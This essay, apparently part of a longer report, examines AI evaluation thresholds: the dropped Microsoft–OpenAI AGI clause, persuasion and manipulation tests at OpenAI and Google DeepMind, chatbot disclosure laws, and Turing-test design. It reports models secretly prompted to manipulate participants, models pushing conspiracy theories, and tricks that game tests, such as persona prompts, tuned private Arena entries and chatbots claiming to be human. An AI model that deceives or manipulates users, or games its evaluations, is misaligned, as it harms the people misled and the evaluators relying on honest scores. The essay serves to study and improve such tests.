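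The Information later reported a cap of $38 billion on the payments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). At a 20 per cent share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. An accountant could check the date and the total, so neither company needs a panel to decide when the payments stop.

The April announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison wrote that "as far as I can tell" the clause was dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, read the phrase about technology progress the same way. Field (2026) states outright in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that the panel no longer exists. The inference that the clause is dead is hard to dispute for the payments, but it is weaker for Microsoft's access to research methods, because the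 announcement doesn't cover them and the panel could have ended that access too.

### Why the companies dropped it

One explanation is that nobody could judge whether a system had crossed the threshold. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim an AGI milestone, and in August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI was "not a super useful term". OpenAI had also written in March that it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is that gradual, experts could reasonably disagree for years about when a system had reached AGI.

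But the companies created the panel after making these remarks, and confirmed the process again in February 2026, so their doubts about the concept alone don't explain why they dropped it in April.

The business reasons fit the timing better. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Directions on Microsoft writes that Microsoft hinted at disputing the deal. OpenAI wanted to sell through more cloud companies and was preparing to go public. Reuters notes that the cap on payments to Microsoft could help OpenAI make a stronger case to investors. Microsoft was increasingly interested in using models from several developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI, and Microsoft accepted a limit on how much it could collect.

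The companies had also reportedly considered removing the clause before the panel existed, in December 2024, when The Information described the profit definition. Microsoft then pressed for its removal in 2025. By April 2026 Microsoft had already secured the models and products it most needed, so an AGI declaration threatened it less than before.

The difficulty of judging AGI probably still contributed, because it made the contract hard to value. An investor can estimate what OpenAI will owe if payments end in 2030 or at a fixed total, but not if they end whenever unnamed experts agree that AGI exists. The April announcement lists "flexibility" and "certainty" as its aims, which fits both explanations. A disputed declaration or a failed attempt to appoint the panel would be better evidence that the threshold was unworkable, but neither company has reported one.

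## Persuasion thresholds and disclosure laws

The AGI panel would have asked experts to judge an AI system as a whole. Other rules depend on how ordinary people react to what a system writes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set internal thresholds for a model's ability to change people's beliefs. The European Union and California require some chatbots to identify themselves as AI unless a reasonable person would realise it anyway.

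### OpenAI's persuasion category

In December 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and graded each risk low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if the ratings were medium or lower after safeguards.

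The system card for GPT-4o, a safety report OpenAI published in August 2024, describes how the company measured persuasion. Participants read articles by GPT-4o or chatted with it about political topics. OpenAI then compared the change in their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the human-written articles overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI decided that this put its text marginally into the medium range.

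OpenAI had fixed its thresholds in advance, so it couldn't move them after seeing the results. But winning three of twelve comparisons is weak evidence of unusual persuasiveness. If a win required only a larger average effect, a model exactly as persuasive as the writers would win about six on average. The model probably received its rating more because the threshold was cautious than because the model was powerful.

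OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice separately, on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. The model's audio clips had 78 per cent of the persuasive effect of clips recorded by people, and its conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of conversations with a person. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later, and OpenAI rated the voice low risk for persuasion.

Later in 2024, OpenAI also used a simpler method to test its o1 model. It took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and had evaluators rate human and AI replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. The model's replies scored higher than roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the human ones. However, an evaluator can rate an argument as persuasive without changing their opinion, and the method doesn't measure whether any effect lasts a week.

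### Why OpenAI dropped the category

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the trial framework with a new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. It covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

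OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work on labelling the origin of online content and its support for state laws on the subject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and calls it "entirely unpersuasive".

OpenAI's reasoning is consistent with its definition. Propaganda that swings an election may kill nobody and have no obvious price. Its effect also depends on the audience, the news media and the other side's campaign, none of which a test of the model can measure. Mowshowitz's post objects that OpenAI was worried only about "mundane and reversible" persuasion, and argues that the threat from future models won't stay that way. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would be dangerous under any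 definition, but the GPT-4o results were very far from showing that ability. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to keep measuring an ability before it becomes dangerous.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. That change also matters for persuasion, because extra training can make a model much better at pleasing people, as Meta's Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena had shown that month.

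OpenAI removed the threshold after sixteen months. It could do this without anyone else's agreement, whereas it needed Microsoft's agreement to change the AGI clause.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite, announcing that it had added harmful manipulation to its list of critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had developed new tests for harmful manipulation.

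The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the level as being reached when a model, by talking to people, can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations that the company has identified. The change must also be one that would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The framework still labels the level exploratory and gives no number for "substantially". An experiment can measure how many people change their minds, but the company has to judge whether severe harm would follow.

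If a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind has to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body has to approve the safety case before the company can release the model. That body may consider whether competitors already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, so the same test result could have different consequences in different years.

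The company also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model crosses the alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may respond by moving the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was badly placed, but it also lets the company change the threshold after seeing the model's score.

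Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an early test with 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a model told to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards arguing for one side. On most measures, the model changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did, but the company concluded that the model had not reached the capability level and was not near the alert threshold, for which the report gives no figure.

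It also found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak evidence that the two were equal, as it was in the small Turing tests that programs passed because nobody found a difference. Suppose each model was measured on 210 people, about half of the 421 in the persuasion condition. If the newer model raised the share who changed their minds from 40 to 50 per cent, a test of that size would miss the increase nearly half the time.

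Google DeepMind has continued to apply the level to new models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against that level and includes a section on independent testing.

### Nine experiments with 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published study using this method. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, covering public policy, personal finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

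Each experiment went as follows:

1. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements.
2. About a third read cards that favoured one option. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one option. Half of these conversations used a model that was also told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, the model was told not to deceive anyone.
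3. Participants gave their opinion again.
4. They then had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers explained this at the end.

The table shows the share of people starting on the other side who switched, and the share of people who committed money.

| Topic and result | Cards | AI told to persuade honestly | AI told to manipulate |
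|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated part of bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The researchers report these results as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 327 people switched sides after talking to the manipulative model and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 1.87. After reading the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first number by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. In percentages, 65 per cent switched after talking to the model and 35 per cent after reading the cards, so the share who switched was less than twice as large with the model, even though the odds ratio is above three.

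In the policy experiments, the model persuaded many more people to switch sides than the cards did, but the difference in donations was small enough to be due to chance. A threshold based only on opinions would therefore overstate how much the model changed what people were willing to do. The researchers measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so their results can't show how many people would have switched back within a week.

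### Why ratings would have missed it

In the policy experiments, the manipulative version of the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3 per cent of its messages, and the other version did so in 8.8 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants who talked to the model rated the manipulative version 4.24 for helpfulness and the other version 4.25.

People noticed only a small difference between the two versions. They rated the manipulative one 3.50 for being balanced and objective, compared with 3.70 for the other. On whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves, the scores were 3.50 and 3.64. All four scores are above the midpoint, although both versions had secret instructions to push people towards one side.

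Ratings would also have misjudged which topics the model influenced most. Participants found the manipulative model more helpful on policy than on finance, where it scored 4.06, but it increased switching over the cards by 30 percentage points in finance and by only about 18 in policy. Ratings did match the effect on health, where participants disliked the model most and it had the least effect. But panelists asked whether the model seemed manipulative would have been unlikely to tell how much it had changed their minds.

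Measuring a change in people also avoids a weakness of Turing tests and Chatbot Arena, where judges can reward a style they like. The researchers in these experiments compared groups randomly assigned to different conditions, so nobody had to recognise good persuasion.

### What the experiments can't settle

The model's score depends on the cards it is compared with. In the health experiments, the researchers presented the cards as reviews by members of a focus group, and 46 per cent of readers switched sides, many more than in the other two areas. That probably helps explain the model's poor result on health. Better-written cards lower the model's score, so a developer that wants to stay below a threshold could improve them. Turing tests have a similar weakness, because a dull confederate raises the program's score.

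Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the model's safeguards may also have made it less persuasive on health. This is reassuring about the product, but the critical level concerns what a model could do without safeguards. Someone who removed them might get a more persuasive model.

Results also differed between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. A company that tested only in the UK could therefore miss a risk elsewhere.

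A harder problem is that changing someone's mind isn't necessarily manipulation. The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. But they measured any change in belief, including changes produced by good arguments, so they call the result "persuasive efficacy". The version told to be honest did about as well as the manipulative one on policy, and nearly as well on finance. Earlier experiments they cite found that models persuade people mainly by giving them many relevant facts. A model that was simply well informed could therefore reach a threshold based on changed minds.

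One alternative is to count attempts at manipulation instead of successes. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 several leading models tried to persuade users of controversial claims and conspiracy theories almost every time. Such tests are cheap and need no human participants. However, Akbulut and colleagues found that more manipulation did not reliably change more minds. People were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt.

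People also find it hard to agree on what counts as an attempt. The researchers used another language model to find manipulative techniques in the transcripts. It was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples checked by experts, but agreed with ordinary people on only 57 per cent of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult examples, experts agreed slightly more with the model than with ordinary people, but agreement with both was poor. A company would have trouble enforcing a threshold for manipulation if people can't agree on which sentences are manipulative.

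The researchers couldn't risk seriously harming anyone, so participants stood to lose a few dollars at most. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the study, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Extrapolating from small donations to "severe scale" is still a matter of judgment, which is a good reason to call the level exploratory. The experiments are still worth continuing because, if they are large enough, they can show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one.

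### The European code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must always assess in their most advanced models. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code describes manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

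Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU AI Act. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. OpenAI and Google both signed, so OpenAI still has to assess manipulation for models it offers in Europe, even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

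The code sets no pass mark either. Each company defines its own measurable risk tiers and has to justify them, and the Commission's AI Office can question its reasoning. This is better than a threshold that a company can drop on its own, but a company that wants to avoid extra duties still chooses the measure, the comparison group and the cutoff.

Article 5 of the Act separately bans some manipulative AI systems. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when the techniques cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An experiment in which people switch funds in an imaginary portfolio can't establish such harm.

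### Two laws on chatbots that seem human

Disclosure laws deal with a simpler question, whether people know that they are talking to a machine.

Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI. The requirement does not apply where the circumstances make this obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Some systems used in law enforcement are also exempt.

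California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person "would be misled to believe" that the chatbot is human, its operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not.

| | Article 50(1) | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems that interact directly with people | Companion chatbots, but not bots used only for purposes such as customer service |
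| When a notice is required | Always, unless the use of AI is obvious | When a reasonable person would be misled |
| Who can act on a violation | Public authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | Injured users, who can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The two laws start from opposite defaults, which matters in doubtful cases. Suppose a chatbot has a human name and photograph, and a small "AI" badge that many users overlook. In Europe, the developer can skip the notice only if it is obvious that the chatbot is an AI. In California, a user who sues has to show that a reasonable person would be misled. A court might require a notice under the European rule but not under the Californian one.

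Neither law requires proof that the company meant to deceive anyone. An older California law, in force since 2019, is much easier to evade because it bans undisclosed bots only when the company meant them to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

### How a court decides without a panel

The reasonable person is a legal standard, so a court does not have to find and test one. Judges and juries have long applied such standards in cases about accidents and misleading advertising. They establish what the user saw, including the app's name, the advertising, the sign-up page and the conversation, and then decide what a sensible person with ordinary knowledge would have understood in that situation.

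The wording of Article 50(1) closely follows the "average consumer" test in European consumer law. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices states that this test "is not a statistical test" and that courts must use their own judgment. In *Gut Springenheide*, a 1998 case about egg labelling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court could normally decide for itself whether a label would mislead such a consumer. A court that found this particularly difficult could order a survey or an expert report as guidance.

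California courts take a similar approach to advertising. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), an appeals court asked whether a significant portion of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. It rejected a standard based on the least sophisticated consumer. A court may apply this reasoning to SB 243, although the law doesn't require it to.

A Turing test could be evidence in such a case but wouldn't decide the outcome. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent shows that people can mistake a model for a human even when they are looking for a machine. A user of a companion app may not be looking for one, just as the psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY had no reason to suspect a program, so a program that fails a Turing test could still mislead a reasonable person. But an app that calls itself an AI companion on every screen might mislead nobody, even if its chatbot would do well in a contest.

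A company also can't win by holding fewer conversations or choosing a favourable panel, since a court can look at how the survey was done and at other evidence. But the company can't run a test in advance and know that it has complied, and different courts may disagree about the same chatbot. Users have to wait for someone to bring a case.

A cautious company can avoid most of that uncertainty by adding a one-line notice, which takes little effort even if it proves unnecessary. The uncertainty would be a serious problem if the consequence were instead a ban on releasing a model, or the end of payments worth billions of dollars.

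### Why better imitation strengthens the duty

As a chatbot becomes more convincing, it becomes less obviously an AI and more likely to mislead a reasonable person. Both changes make the law more likely to require a notice, so the developer gains nothing by arguing that its chatbot is too good to be detected.

A developer could try to avoid the disclosure duty by making its chatbot seem less human, but users would then realise that it was a machine, which is the purpose of the law. If a developer instead hides its model's ability to manipulate people, the model can still manipulate them.

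An operator could still comply in form only, for example by displaying a notice at sign-up and then letting the chatbot insist months later that it is a real person. SB 243 partly addresses this problem for children. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, whether or not a reasonable person would be misled. By default, it must also repeat the reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, which the law does not require for adults.

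The standard also changes with public knowledge. As people get used to chatbots, courts may expect a reasonable person to suspect one more readily, which would weaken the duty even as imitation improves. Courts should be careful about this, since the Finnish judges who mistakenly took slang as a sign of a human were familiar with language models. The standard may also fail to protect unusually trusting people. The AI Act's preamble partly addresses this with guidance that developers should consider age and disability when a system is intended for vulnerable groups.

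The more basic objection to disclosure is that it may not protect people from influence. Weizenbaum's users knew ELIZA was a program and confided in it anyway. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments also knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In the finance experiments, more than 60 per cent of those who initially favoured the other option still switched to the one the chatbot was secretly promoting.

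## Which design features make a human-judged test harder to game

Organisers of human-judged tests have usually changed their rules only after somebody exploited the old ones. The table compares the main cases but omits the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, which is still open, and the AGI panel, which never gave a verdict.

| Test | Who judged | Time | What judges could not do | What worked | What happened next |
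|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARRY, 1972 | Psychiatrists and computer scientists reading transcripts | No limit | Ask their own questions | The role of a paranoid patient | Colby's group tried random replies, which also passed |
| First Loebner contest, 1991 | Ten members of the public | About 7 minutes | Leave the topic or use "trickery" | Whimsical nonsense | Organisers dropped both limits in 1995 |
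| Later Loebner contests, 1995–2018 | Small panels, often journalists or academics | 5 to 25 minutes | Very little | Stored jokes, rudeness and changes of subject | Screening questions and longer games beside a human |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 30 judges | 5 minutes for two partners | Be discourteous | A foreign child's persona, and "unsure" verdicts that counted as successes | Organisers published the transcripts a year later |
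| GPT-4.5, 2025 | 284 students and online participants | 5 minutes for two partners | No special limits | A persona prompt | Researchers repeated the test with 15 minutes and GPT-5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2025 | Website visitors | No fixed limit | Ask the models who they were | A specially tuned entry and private test runs | Entries must match the released model |
| Persuasion tests, 2024–2026 | People whose change of opinion researchers measured | Usually one conversation | See the model's instructions | No known gaming, but the comparison text affects the score | OpenAI dropped its threshold and Google DeepMind added one |

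Chatbots in Turing-test contests keep using the same tricks. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) attributes Eugene Goostman's success to its persona, frequent changes of subject, turning questions back on the judge, humour and random typos. Loebner entrants had used all of these by 1996.

Eight features could make such tests harder to game, but researchers have measured the benefit of only some of them.

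| Feature | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judges skilled at spotting AI text | Strong for articles, weak for live chat | Few people qualify, and they do not represent the public |
| Freedom to ask anything | Judges who asked odd questions did better, but nobody assigned them to do so | Conversations become less like ordinary use |
| A human comparison and a weak control | Both have exposed misleading scores | Another person in every game, and extra games for the control |
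| Many games and a margin fixed in advance | Follows from statistics | Hundreds of hours of people's time |
| Limited attempts and full publication | Hidden attempts inflate scores, but the remedy is mostly untested | Developers lose privacy, and entrants can study the record |
| Testing the released system | One clear case, Llama 4 | A new test for each version |
| Independent control of prompts | Prompts matter greatly, but the remedy is untested | Skilled staff and access to the model |
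| AI judges | From much better than people to much worse | Cheap to run, but organisers must keep rechecking them |

### Judges who know how AI writes

The best evidence for using expert judges comes from a study of written articles. In 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer published an experiment in which people judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. People who often used language models for writing did far better than those who did not, and the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article.

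Pooling probably explains some of this accuracy. If five judges each have a 90 per cent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 99 per cent of the time.

Experience seems to help much less in live chat. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) found no consistent benefit from knowing about language models or using chatbots often.

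Judging an article differs from judging a chat in several ways. An article contains hundreds of words, while a five-minute game had a median of eight short messages. People who write with a language model learn its usual prose style, but a persona prompt includes instructions to avoid that style. A reader can reread an article, while a judge in a chat has to think of questions in limited time. It is hard to know which difference matters most without an experiment in which the same people do both tasks.

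Pooling judges' votes can also make the verdict less accurate. Judges facing GPT-4.5 with its persona were right only 27 per cent of the time. If five such judges voted independently, the majority would be right in only about 13 per cent of games.

Organisers could choose judges by testing applicants on past conversations, instead of relying on credentials or confidence. The philosophers who judged the 2008 Loebner contest were well credentialed and confident, but they were still wrong almost half the time. The test conversations would have to come from recent models, since a judge who has learned to spot last year's chatbots may be looking for patterns that newer ones no longer show.

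Skilled judges are less suitable if the test is meant to predict whether ordinary people will mistake a chatbot for a person, because an expert panel's results would underestimate how often that happens.

### Freedom to ask odd questions

Programs did much worse in 1995, when the Loebner organisers dropped the topic limits, but the judges that year also knew more about computers. In Jones and Bergen's games, the few judges who tried jailbreaks or nonsense were the most accurate, but they may have been better judges anyway. An experiment could settle whether these tactics help by telling a randomly chosen half of the judges to use them.

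The small live test by Zhang and colleagues suggests why questioning can work. Judges identified GPT-3.5 Turbo in all ten conversations. *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the judges asked about personal experience, family and emotions, and that refusals to answer sometimes gave the model away. Its typing speed and message length were further clues. When the researchers ran a larger test with a version of Llama 3 whose safeguards they had disabled, the judges started making mistakes.

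The same question can expose one model and not another. Questions about feelings exposed a model with strict safeguards but were among the least useful against models with a persona prompt. A developer can also remove the behaviour that a popular question reveals.

Players of the 2023 game "Human or Not?" tried to spot models by asking about recent news, assuming the models' training would be out of date. But most of the models had internet access and knew about some recent events, according to AI21 Labs, which made the game. Players also asked "Do you believe in God?", a question that Floridi and colleagues had criticised in 2009.

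If judges used a fixed list of good questions, developers would soon prepare for them, as they did for the Loebner screening questions. Judges need the freedom to invent new questions and follow up on evasive answers. This adds little expense, but it makes the conversation artificial. Hostile questioning is a good test of whether a program can withstand scrutiny, but it doesn't show well whether the program would mislead a lonely user who suspects nothing.

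### A human beside the program

A program's score means little without a human score from the same judges. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which judges called GPT-4 human in 49.7 per cent of games with its best prompt, and called real people human 66 per cent of the time. GPT-4's score was far above the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast but about 16 points below the human score.

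A test is also harder to game when the judge sees both partners at once. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, was right 77 per cent of the time when it classified the hidden partners' messages one conversation at a time, and 89 per cent of the time when it was given a person's conversation and a program's together and had to pick the human one.

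A judge classifying a single conversation needs a cutoff for how human it must seem, and a badly placed cutoff causes errors. With a pair, the judge only has to decide which conversation seems more human. Comparing two scores also reduces the effect of noise. Under a standard statistical model, a judge who is right 77 per cent of the time on single conversations should be right about 86 per cent of the time on pairs, which is close to GPTZero's result.

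The test also depends on the confederates, the humans whom judges compare with the program. A confederate who lies or knows too much loses votes to the program, as several did in the Loebner contests. Organisers can give confederates the same preparation as the program, pay them when judges recognise them as human, and use many of them to limit the effect of any one. These measures seem sensible, but most of the evidence for them comes from contests that went wrong without them.

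### A program that should fail

Including a control arm has helped in at least two tests. In the PARRY test, even random replies passed, which exposed the test's weakness. In Jones and Bergen's games, ELIZA's low score showed that the judges were not all guessing.

A panel that can spot ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, may still miss small differences between a person and a good language model. A better design would include several controls of increasing quality. If judges can detect a model from two years ago but not the new one, the new model's pass is more convincing than if they can detect only ELIZA.

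Organisers can also give some judges a hint. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) had 50 psychology students read 20 dialogues between a doctor and a patient. A person played the patient in ten dialogues and an AI system did in the other ten. Half the students received a short written hint about how to tell the AI patients from the human ones. If the hint improves accuracy, the dialogues differ in a way that the other students are missing. If it doesn't, either the dialogues are very similar or the hint is bad.

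Another simple check is to change the question judges are asked. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people and AI models read two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by an AI. Some versions of the task asked them to pick the human's answer, and others the AI's. Both versions give judges the same information, so a large difference in accuracy would mean that the wording of the question affects the result. The judges also rated their confidence and explained their choice, which helps researchers find out whether they relied on easily faked cues such as typos.

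### Equivalence testing

Small tests favour the program when a pass means that judges did no better than guessing. An equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that the program differs from a person by more than a stated margin, and the program passes only if the results are strong enough to reject that assumption.

For a three-party test, it works as follows:

1. Before the first game, the organisers choose a margin. Suppose they decide that a win rate between 45 and 55 per cent is close enough to a person's.
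2. They also fix the number of games, so that nobody can stop when the score looks good.
3. After the games, they test whether the true win rate is above 45 per cent, and separately whether it is below 55 per cent. Each test has a 5 per cent risk of error.
4. The program passes only if it meets both conditions. This is the same as requiring the whole 90 per cent confidence interval to lie between 45 and 55.

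A program that wins 500 of 1,000 games has an interval from about 47 to 53 per cent, so it passes. A program that wins 50 of 100 has the same win rate, but its interval runs from about 42 to 58 per cent, so the result is undecided. A program that wins 400 of 1,000 has an interval from about 37 to 43 per cent, so judges can tell it from a person more often than the margin allows.

GPT-4.5 with its persona would fail this version because it won too often. If the organisers only care whether a program is at least as convincing as a person, they can drop the upper limit.

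The main drawback is that organisers need to run many games. The table shows roughly how many they need to give a program that judges cannot tell from a person an 80 per cent chance of passing.

| Win rates that count as equivalent | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 35 to 65% | 95 |
| 40 to 60% | 210 |
| 45 to 55% | 860 |
| 48 to 52% | 5,350 |

Each game occupies both a judge and a confederate, so 860 five-minute games would take about 143 hours of people's time, and 860 two-hour games would take about 3,440 hours. A demanding margin and long conversations are both desirable, but few organisers could manage both in the same test.

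These numbers are also valid only if the games are independent. Verdicts from the same judge tend to be alike, so 860 games with 20 judges provide less evidence than 860 games with 860 judges. Adding more games does not correct a mistake that most judges share, such as the belief that chatbots cannot write slang.

Somebody has to decide whether a program that wins 44 per cent of its games is close enough to a person, because statistics cannot determine the margin. This decision is best made before the test by someone with no stake in the result. The rules also have to state what follows from an undecided result, or whoever benefits from it will claim it as a victory.

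### Limited attempts and published results

A large panel of judges offers less protection if an entrant can keep trying and report only its best result. The clearest example is Meta, which tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena.

If a program may enter a test more than once, organisers can compensate by making each attempt harder to pass by luck. With five attempts, allowing a 1 per cent risk of error in each instead of 5 per cent keeps the total risk at no more than 5 per cent. For a margin of 45 to 55 per cent, each attempt then needs about 1,300 games instead of about 860. The rules also have to define an attempt, because a developer could make a trivial change to a program and enter it as a new one.

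Organisers can also require entrants to register each test publicly before it starts. Jones and Bergen registered their original experiments, as did Segersven and Henttonen. Registration doesn't prevent a developer from testing in private, but it lets readers notice when a registered test's result is missing.

Publishing the transcripts has already helped people find errors. Readers used them to identify wrong verdicts at the 2008 Loebner contest and to learn that only six judges had called Eugene Goostman human. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) argues for running such tests on open platforms, because a company that runs one on its own service controls the design, the data and the analysis.

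Publishing material from a test can make the next one easier to game, because entrants learn from it, as Jason Hutchens did in 1996. Hager and colleagues analysed their AI judges' errors in detail but kept the list of exploitable cues private, because developers could use it to tune their systems to the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish the transcripts after the verdict, then use new judges and questions for the next test.

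### Testing the system people can use

Since Meta's tuned Llama 4 entry, Chatbot Arena has required a developer's entry to be identical to the model it releases.

If anyone can download the model, the organisers can easily check that the tested version matches the released one by comparing the files. This is harder when the model runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can change it without telling anyone. The organisers could buy access as ordinary customers and check whether the answers are similar to those in the test, though this might miss small changes.

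A released system may also do worse than its model could, because its safeguards can reveal that it is a machine, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals sometimes did in the live test by Zhang and colleagues. Organisers interested in capability would therefore need to test both the product and a version without safeguards, and report the scores separately.

The cost grows with the number of versions, and a test that takes a year cannot keep up with products that change every few months.

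### Independent control of prompts

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so whoever writes the prompt partly decides the result. Under independent control, the organisers, or a team they appoint, would write the instructions for every model.

A team comparing models could copy Jones and Bergen's procedure, trying several prompts in a pilot study and testing the best ones again in new games. It should try the same number of prompts on each model, because a model tested with fifty prompts is more likely to get a good one than a model tested with five. A single prompt shared by all models may suit one of them better than the others, even though it seems fairer.

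Segersven and Henttonen reduced human control over the persona prompt by having the model generate it. If organisers gave every model the same description of the test and used the prompt each one wrote, neither developers nor organisers could favour a model by writing it better instructions. The score would then also reflect the model's ability to work out what makes a person seem human.

The main weakness of independent control is that the outside team may be less skilled than the developer, and a low score would then reflect the team's poor elicitation. Developers could submit suggestions for the team to test alongside its own, but this requires time, staff and full access to the model. Nobody has compared independent control with developer control in a Turing test, so the argument for independent control depends on how much prompts affect the results.

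### AI judges that read transcripts

AI judges are cheap, do not get tired and can read thousands of conversations. Hager and colleagues tested many of them on 557 pairs of transcripts. In each pair, one conversation was with a person and the other was with a program. The table compares the best AI judges with the people who judged the original games.

| Judge | All pairs | Programs without a persona | Programs with a persona | ELIZA |
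|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | Similar to its score with a persona | Similar to its score without one | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% | 100% |
| Human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% | Not reported separately |

GPTZero and the language-model judges have different weaknesses. GPTZero looks for statistical patterns typical of text from language models, and a persona seems to leave those patterns intact. But ELIZA isn't a language model, so GPTZero did little better than guessing on it, while both language-model judges always identified it as a machine. These judges probably relied more on what the partners said, and a good persona could mislead them as it misled people.

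Using both human and AI judges might cover the weaknesses of each, but Hager and colleagues did not test a combination. Their AI judges also had two advantages. Human judges had already asked the questions, including some designed to expose a machine, and the best AI judges were newer than the programs they assessed, so they may have seen those programs' writing in training. Judges of a newly released model would not have the second advantage.

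Older results were less encouraging. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people who judged from transcripts were all less accurate than the people who had asked the questions. Asking questions may help, or those who judged from transcripts may have had different ideas about how machines talk.

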